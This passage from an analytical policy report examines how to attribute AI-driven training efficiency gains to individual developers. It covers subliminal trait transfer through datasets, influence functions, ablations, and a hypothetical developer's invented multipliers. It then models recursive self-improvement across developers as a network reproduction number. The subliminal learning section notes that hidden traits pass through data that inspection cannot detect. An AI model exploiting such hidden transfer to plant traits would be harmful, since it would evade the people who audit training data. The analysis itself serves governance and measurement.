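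The effect often fails when the teacher and student are different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, using three favourite animals in each direction. None of the six combinations showed convincing transfer. For example, Qwen students named dogs 10.1% of the time before training, and 5.2% after training on numbers from OLMo teachers that preferred dogs. The same limit seems to apply when a student learns from scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student picked up a judge's hidden preference from the judge's scores alone, but not detectably when the judge was built on a different model.

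However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student do not need to share starting weights, training data, size or design. This shows that transfer between different models is possible, but not that it is common. In some of its experiments, the student could also learn from the teacher's probabilities for every token, which contain much more information than a downloaded dataset.

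The main consequence for D's ledger is that inspecting a dataset's contents cannot establish what it passed on. The inherited trait may also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with one favourite colour often came to prefer a related colour. But most experiments on subliminal learning concern preferences, and there is little evidence so far that it passes on skills valuable enough to change a compute multiplier. D would probably learn more by measuring its model's performance than by searching for hidden traits.

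### Leave-one-out and influence functions

The usual definition of a training example's contribution is a counterfactual called leave-one-out:

*contribution of z = performance of the model trained on all the data − performance of the model trained on all the data except z*

Finding this exactly requires a new training run for every example. Influence functions estimate it from the finished model by asking what would happen if *z* had counted slightly less during training. For a test question *q*, the estimate is:

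*rise in loss on q without z ≈ (1/n) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts, and *n* is the number of training examples. The gradient *g(z)* describes how small changes to each weight would affect the loss on *z*, and *g(q)* describes the same for the question *q*. The Hessian, *H*, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. If learning *z* moves the weights in a direction that also lowers the loss on *q*, the estimate is positive, since the model would have done worse on *q* without *z*.

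The formula rests on assumptions that large models tend to break:

- Training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would lower the loss. Developers usually stop earlier.
- The loss curves upwards in every direction, so that *H* has a usable inverse. In neural networks it is often flat in some directions or curves downwards.
- Removing the data changes the weights only slightly. That is plausible for a single web page but not for a dataset that supplies a large part of the training.
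- The effects of examples add up. If two datasets teach the same skill, removing either does little harm but removing both does a lot, and adding the separate estimates would miss most of their value.

*Under the Influence* (2026) also lists sensitivity to chance in retraining, since two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes the method as comparatively inaccurate for models with very many weights and proposes a correction. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews literature in which a plain search for matching words sometimes does better than the gradient methods.

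Influence functions may still help D find which parts of a dataset are worth testing properly. But they estimate a change in loss, not a compute multiplier, and they apply only to training examples, so they can't estimate the effect of D's routine or schedule.

### Retraining without an item

An ablation, in which D trains the model again without an item, works for code, data and schedules, but it takes a lot of compute. To check influence estimates for just 50 examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, 2,550 times. Each of 50 random starting points needed one run with all the data and 50 runs that each left out a different example.

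D has fewer items to test. Its three borrowed items can be combined in eight ways, so testing each combination five times would take 40 runs. If each run used 1% of the compute for D's final model, all 40 would use 40% of that compute. D would also need runs at other sizes to convert a difference in scores into a difference in compute. Including each of the 20 small fixes as a separate item would raise the number of combinations to more than eight million.

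*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) reduces the computation needed by retraining a small substitute model once for each data source, with that source left out. It also tests averaging influence scores over a few documents from each source, but treats the result as a supplement to retraining.

Whoever runs an ablation also has to choose what replaces the missing item. Instead of the AI-filtered dataset, D could train on unfiltered web pages, its old dataset, or the human-made version worth 1.20 in the earlier example. Compared with the human-made version, the AI version would be credited with a factor of only 1.25 ÷ 1.20, or about 1.04. A regulator can't determine by experiment which comparison it ought to use.

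The gain from items used together can't be divided among them in a unique way, because each item's share depends on which of the others were already in place. But a limit on D's total doesn't require dividing the credit among the three borrowed items, because D can test them as a group, as it could with the small fixes.

### How studies divide past progress

Researchers have tried to divide up much larger gains. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct that figure from individual innovations. They trained models with up to 29 million parameters and extrapolated the trends to 2023 compute budgets.

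| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the older LSTM design to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6-fold |
| Unexplained | 6.5-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, nearly a fifth of the total is unexplained. It could be due to better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations, or errors in the extrapolation, which could be large. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two designs' scaling trends by 25%, their reconstructed total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The unexplained part could therefore be anywhere from nothing to 45-fold.

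Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, divided the credit very differently. They combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained small models on the combinations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues credited most progress to the transformer, but they started from an older design and didn't test any datasets. Patel and Han started with a transformer, so its invention could not appear among their gains. Each division of credit depends heavily on where the researchers started and what they varied.

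Patel and Han concluded that the gains from data and recipes were mostly independent, since adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. The gains look less independent when measured in compute. If they were independent, the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold, but the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year amounts to only about 15-fold over six years. Effects that add up in test scores can therefore still overlap when researchers convert them to compute.

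Gundlach and colleagues found even stronger overlap in one experiment. The separate gains from four improvements to the transformer should have multiplied to 3.55-fold, but together the improvements gave only 1.33-fold. The estimate of 22,000 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

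Neither study tried to separate AI-made improvements from human ones, and Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. D's problem is smaller in one way, because D knows which three items it borrowed and can test them directly.

### A range for developer D

Suppose D has run a few small tests and estimated each inherited gain as a range instead of a single figure. Like the rest of the example, these ranges are invented.

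| Item | Earlier figure | Range | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routine | 1.10 | 1.05–1.15 | It may help less in a large training run |
| Filtered dataset | 1.25 | 1.10–1.40 | Its value depends on the model's size and the data it replaces |
| Training schedule | 1.05 | 1.00–1.10 | AI may only have corrected the paper's English |

Multiplying the low ends gives an inherited gain of about 1.16, and multiplying the high ends gives about 1.77. With D's own-use gain held fixed at 1.15 to keep the example simple, the total is between 1.33 and 2.04, so D could be above or below the limit of 1.5.

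Both ends are unlikely, since all three figures would have to be at their lowest or highest together. If the true values vary independently and are equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranges on a logarithmic scale, D has about an 86% chance of being over the limit. That might justify an inspection, but it seems a weak basis for stopping a training run.

The calculation also assumes that the gains don't overlap. The next table applies the overlap from the studies above to all four of D's gains, in proportion on a logarithmic scale.

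| Overlap | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.66 | 2.04 |
| As between data and recipes in Patel and Han | 1.22 | 1.44 | 1.66 |
| As among all the changes tested by Gundlach and colleagues | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| As among their four transformer improvements | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.17 |

The middle estimate falls below 1.5 with any of the three measured overlaps. To stay above 1.5, the combined gain would have to be at least 80% of the logarithmic total. D's items may overlap less than these did, but even perfect measurements of each item on its own could give D the wrong answer about the limit.

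### What would narrow the range

The most useful experiment would be to train with all three items and with none, at several sizes. This would account for overlap among the items and show whether their joint gain grows or shrinks with scale. With an own-use gain of 1.15 and no overlap between own use and the borrowed items, D is over the limit if the joint inherited gain is above about 1.30.

The measurements would have to be precise, because 1.30 is only about 10% below the earlier estimate of 1.44. Patel and Han give their joint yearly gain as 1.57, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. This is an average over six years, so the range for the total gain is much wider, from about 11-fold to 20-fold. A small change may be easier to measure than six years of progress, especially if each pair of runs starts from the same random weights. D would probably still need many more repeats than the three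 or so that Patel and Han used for most of their measurements.

Better records could remove some of the doubt without any training:

- The paper's authors could keep their prompts. If these showed that a model only edited the text, D could remove the schedule from the calculation.
- The firm behind the dataset could publish the pages it started with and the filter's scores. D could then compare the AI filter with a simple one that people had designed, using the same pages.
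- Publishers could release their own ablations, as the Allen Institute did for the maths data that GPT-4.1 edited. Tests at two or more sizes would be more useful to D than a single benchmark score.

D should start with the dataset, which accounts for more than half the width of the inherited range on a logarithmic scale. But even if D narrowed the dataset's range to 1.20–1.30, the total could still be anywhere from about 1.45 to 1.89, so it could be above or below the limit.

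The own-use gain is harder to measure, because D can retrain a model without a borrowed dataset but can't repeat the year with engineers who never used AI. If that gain were 1.05 rather than 1.15, the joint inherited gain would have to reach about 1.43 before D exceeded the limit.

Until someone runs the joint test, D's case depends on who has the burden of proof. A regulator that had to prove a violation would fail, because D's low estimate is 1.33 even without overlap. If D had to prove it was under the 1.5 limit, it would fail too, unless it could show that its gains overlapped heavily. A workable rule could require the joint test only from developers whose range includes the limit, which would spare developers clearly under it most of the work.

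## Whether the ecosystem can accelerate while every developer stays under its limit

D's tests could measure how much D gained from other developers, but not the effect of D passing gains back. Suppose D trains a better coding model on a public dataset, uses the model to improve a training routine, and publishes the routine. The firm behind the dataset then uses the routine to train a better data filter, and publishes a better dataset. Each company's use of AI may be modest, yet every round makes the next one easier. If such loops are strong enough, the field could speed up even while every developer stays under the limit on its own use.

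Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a preprint from August, works out when this kind of feedback would start to amplify itself.

### The reproduction number for one developer

Burtsev begins with one developer whose AI systems help to build their own successors. Capability in his model means how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. What follows a small improvement in capability depends on three quantities:

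- *a*, the recursive gain, is how much the improvement would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- *χ*, the operational closure, is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the successor system.
- *σ*, the frontier hardening, is how much harder the improvement makes further progress.

The reproduction number is *R = χa/σ*. Suppose a small improvement could raise research productivity by 2%, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 1.25% harder. *R* is then (0.5 × 2) ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, so each improvement leads to a smaller one. If three quarters survived, *R* would be 1.2 and successive improvements would grow.

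*χ* can be high even when people are involved at every step, if they evaluate and adopt AI's work efficiently. A fully autonomous system has a low *χ* if its results keep failing tests.

In the basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing *R*, because they speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. Fast progress therefore does not prove that *R* is above 1, and an industry-wide trigger based on speed could go off while *R* is below 1. A developer whose *R* has only just passed 1 may also look much the same as before. *R* can fall again because *σ* rises as a line of research runs out, at least until a breakthrough opens new possibilities.

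### Adding other developers

For several developers, Burtsev replaces the single number with a square table of numbers, the matrix *K*. The entry *K_ij* measures how much developer *j*'s improvements add to developer *i*'s research, relative to how quickly *i*'s research is getting harder. The diagonal entries, where *i* = *j*, are the developers' own reproduction numbers. The other entries cover everything useful that passes between developers, including papers, software, staff who change jobs, and access to the same models.

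The network reproduction number is the spectral radius of *K*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Since *K* has no negative entries, this is roughly the factor by which the developers' combined gains multiply in each development cycle, once those gains have had time to spread. Burtsev shows that, in a network without delays, small gains die out if the number is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

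Suppose five developers each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each unit of gain at one developer also produces 0.12 units at each of the other four. If all five start with a gain of one unit, then one cycle later each has 0.6 from its own work and 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 from the others. The network number is therefore 1.08, although every developer would be far below 1 alone. With transfers of 0.08 instead of 0.12, the network number would be 0.92.

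The next table follows a gain that starts at one developer, with transfers of 0.12. It counts time in whole cycles, a simplification of Burtsev's equations, in which time is continuous.

| Cycles later | First developer | Each of the other four | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 2.16 |

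The first developer's part of the gain shrinks for five cycles before it starts to grow. An auditor who examined only that developer could easily conclude that the gain was shrinking, even though the total had been rising from the start.

A network number above 1 would not necessarily cause a sudden takeoff, because the delay before an improvement leads to better research limits how fast growth can be. If that delay were half a year everywhere, a small extra gain in this network would take at least four and a half years to double. With a network number of 1.5, it could double in about ten months.

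Feedback can greatly amplify improvements even when the network number is below 1. With transfers of 0.08, an improvement and those that follow from it eventually add up to 12.5 times the size of the first (1 + 0.92 + 0.92² and so on), compared with 2.5 times without transfers. A regulator who wanted to limit how much AI speeds up the field, and not just prevent runaway growth, would need to keep the network number well below 1.

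### What a limit on each developer has to include

Burtsev stops at the network number, but a standard argument about matrices connects it to rules on single developers. Add up the entries in a developer's row of *K*, which gives its own reproduction number plus everything it receives. The network number can't be larger than the largest of these row sums:

1. Gains can be divided among the developers so that each developer's gain multiplies by the same factor in every cycle. That factor is the network number.
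2. Pick the developer with the largest gain, and call the gain *m*. A cycle later, its gain is *m* times the network number.
3. That new gain is also the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the gain of the developer it comes from.
4. None of those gains is larger than *m*, so the sum is at most *m* times the row sum.
5. The network number is therefore no larger than this developer's row sum, and so no larger than the largest row sum.

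A limit that keeps every row sum below 1 would therefore keep the network below 1, and a regulator could apply it to one developer at a time. This supports counting inherited gains, since a limit on each developer can be enough if it includes the gains the developer receives.

A limit on each developer's own use does not by itself guarantee that the ecosystem won't accelerate. In the example, every developer meets a limit of 0.6 whether the network number is 0.92 or 1.08. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would reduce the network number from 1.08 to 0.98, but adding a sixth developer like the others would raise it to 1.10. To set a safe limit on own use, a regulator would have to know how much passes between developers, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

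Own use doesn't exactly match the diagonal of *K*, though. If D's engineers rent another company's model, an own-use rule counts the help, but in *K* it is an off-diagonal transfer from the other company. An own-use rule therefore covers part of what passes between developers, but leaves out shared code, data and papers.

The limit on row sums can be stricter than necessary. Suppose D joins the five developers in the version with transfers of 0.08. D's own number is 0.2, it receives 0.3 from each of the others, and it publishes nothing. D's row sum is 1.7, far over the limit. D may become much more capable, but none of its gains reach the other developers, so the network number stays at 0.92 and the network doesn't amplify.

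The same argument works for columns, since swapping the rows and columns of a matrix leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. A developer's column sum is its own number plus what it adds to everyone else. If every column sum is below 1, so is the network number. D's column sum is only 0.2, so a limit on column sums would not restrict D, but it would restrict the developers that publish the most useful work. Those developers would find it hard to comply, because a publisher rarely knows how much its work helped others. Howard's proposal would lower the leader's own number and raise what its model adds to everyone else, so it could raise or lower the network number.

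A regulator would also have to apply the same kind of limit to every developer, either on row sums or on column sums. Suppose A and B each have an own number of 0.5, A receives 0.4 from B, and B receives 1.0 from A. A's row sum and B's column sum are both 0.9, so A could pass the row test and B could pass the column test even though the network number is about 1.13, which is above 1.

### Why D's multipliers cannot go into the matrix

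The entries in *K* are marginal effects, meaning how much a *further* small improvement would help later research. An attribution threshold applies to the total size of a gain, such as D's inherited 1.44, which can be very different from the marginal effect of improving further.

The AI-filtered dataset could make D's model much better at school science questions but no better at research, so the dataset would have a large multiplier and contribute almost nothing to *K*. A tool that finds bugs in experiments might have a multiplier of only 1.01 for the current model but speed up every later project. So a cap of 1.5 on gains doesn't correspond to a row sum of 1, and a developer could stay within either limit while exceeding the other.

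The row-sum result therefore supports counting what developers receive, but not the ledger D would keep. Anthropic's threshold, which concerns a doubling in the rate of progress, would not reveal the network number either.

### Burtsev's three scenarios

Burtsev also simulates three ways of organising AI research. Capability runs from 0 today to 1, the limit of the current research approach. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many important tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback from AI to research, AGI would take 24 years and superintelligence 96. He chose this speed so that AGI would arrive in 2050, in line with surveys of experts.

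| Scenario | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, weak transfer | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem, strong transfer | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition, uneven transfer | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

In the closed scenario, the leading laboratory starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1 and the other two start below it. In the open and global scenarios, every developer or bloc starts below 1, but transfers raise the global network's number to about 1.15. The open ecosystem reaches AGI about eight months before the closed one, despite a fifth less research effort. Its lead grows to nearly four years by superintelligence.

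These times are not forecasts. Burtsev writes that direct evidence does not yet constrain the recursive gain, the way closure rises with capability, or the rate of hardening, and that all the strategic parameters are illustrative. The open ecosystem amplifies strongly because he assigned it strong transfers. The scenarios also differ in effort and delay, so they can't isolate the effect of openness. They show that the mechanism could matter a great deal under some assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold.

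In a simulation of a single developer, weak feedback brings AGI 2.7 years sooner and superintelligence 22 years sooner than no feedback, even though the reproduction number never reaches 1. Much of the acceleration that worries people could therefore happen below that threshold.

### Whether feedback is already strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arrived independently at a similar condition and tried to put numbers into it. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

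- **The return to research effort.** The compute needed for a given capability has fallen about 3-fold a year, and research effort has grown about 3-fold a year, so they set the return to 1.
- **The effect of better methods on capability.** They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points.
- **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is the least certain of the three. It has to be at least 15% per ECI point for the product to reach 1.

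To estimate the third quantity, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this range and used the 4-fold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey for the end. Spread over 16 points, a 4-fold rise is about 9% per point. They consider the 4-fold figure very likely too high and conclude that feedback is not currently strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening. Using a survey about a different model, Mythos Preview, also adds some error.

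Multiplying the three estimates gives about 0.56, which plays much the same role as Burtsev's reproduction number. The result depends heavily on the first estimate. The paper also lists a newer figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in which efficiency improves 10-fold a year once every stage of development is included. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, which is below 9%. But research effort may also have grown faster than 3-fold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

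A METR note (2026) by two of the paper's authors calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise, since the latest points may have helped research more than the earlier ones.

It is also unclear whether the 0.56 covers only a developer's own loop or includes what the developer receives from others. The 3-fold efficiency figure comes from models across the industry, so it reflects methods that companies learned from one another. The staff growth and survey figures come from individual companies. If 0.56 already includes transfers, and the leading developers are alike, the network number is also about 0.56. If it covers only a developer's own loop, transfers of 0.11 from each of four others would be enough to bring the network number to 1. Cunningham and colleagues don't model separate developers,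 so their calculation doesn't show whether the network number is below 1.

Feedback could also come in spurts. AI may help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, and some of these leave little room for improvement. The paper cites low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency and so can improve only 2-fold. Many of the AI-made improvements that developers publish may be of this kind, and they could raise the entries in *K* only temporarily.

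### How much spreads between developers

Many economic models treat better methods as common property, so they do not address this question. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this assumption but acknowledges that a frontier company may keep some innovations from spreading.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate shared progress from private advantages. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related scores on a knowledge and reasoning test to training compute, release date and developer. Over roughly a year and a half, progress shared across the field had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Private advantages were also large. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

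The 7.5-fold figure doesn't measure transfer, because it would be the same if every company had made the same discoveries separately. The method may also misclassify some transfers as private advantages. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models as private advantages, but a developer may have taken both from someone else.

Their results suggest that borrowed methods matter less at the frontier, where compute explained 80–90% of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help more when a developer has more compute. An idea from a small laboratory could therefore help a large company more than it helps the laboratory, so *K_ij* and *K_ji* may differ greatly.

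Another approach is to measure how long followers take to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it counted the lag from the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model. When the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in capability was 8 ECI points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

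The true lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, and closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

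Older cases had similar or longer delays. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but that an open model as good as GPT-3 took 23 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. It also suggests that a breakthrough can help rivals even if its method stays secret, because they learn that the goal is achievable and invest in reaching it. A ledger of borrowed items would not include this help.

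These lags measure time, whereas the entries in *K* measure strength. In Burtsev's single-developer model, a shorter delay makes gains grow faster once the reproduction number is above 1, but it doesn't raise that number. A four-month lag could occur with strong transfers, or with followers who borrow almost nothing and make the same discoveries slightly later. The lag does suggest that an own-use rule can't depend on secrecy to keep developers apart for long. Months may also become a misleading unit if research accelerates. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* points out that two months of inside knowledge could then represent much more progress than it does now.

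### What would estimate the matrix

To estimate the diagonal entries, a developer could randomly assign research teams a newer or older model and compare how much each group improves the company's training methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest such a trial, as well as a cheaper survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The developer would then have to check how many improvements reached its next model, because a gain that fails in testing doesn't feed back.

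Growth rates offer a rougher method. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of compute. Each part of the feedback can then be written as a ratio of observable growth to growth in research inputs. The distinction matters because getting more AI labour from the same compute doesn't make up for missing ability. According to the paper, probably no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher.

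Companies hold most of the relevant data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their methods are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. But even complete figures from every company would mainly help estimate the diagonal terms, which are the effects of each company's AI on its own research.

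Measuring how much one developer gains from another's published work requires evidence from both. When a developer publishes a dataset, researchers could compare developers who adopt it early with similar developers who don't. Early adopters may already be better at research, so the publisher could make the comparison fairer by randomly choosing who gets the dataset a few months early. Researchers would measure the adopters' later research as well as the score of the first model they trained on the dataset. Papers are harder to test this way, because nobody can stop a researcher from passing on an idea.

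With five developers, *K* has 25 entries, 20 of which are transfers. A regulator may not need to estimate each one, because the network number always lies between the smallest and largest row sums. Each row sum is a developer's own feedback plus everything it receives. If all five were between 0.7 and 0.9, the network number would be too. This holds only if the matrix includes everyone who takes part in the loop. Universities and smaller publishers would need their own rows, because an improvement can pass from one large company to another through a laboratory that no limit covers.
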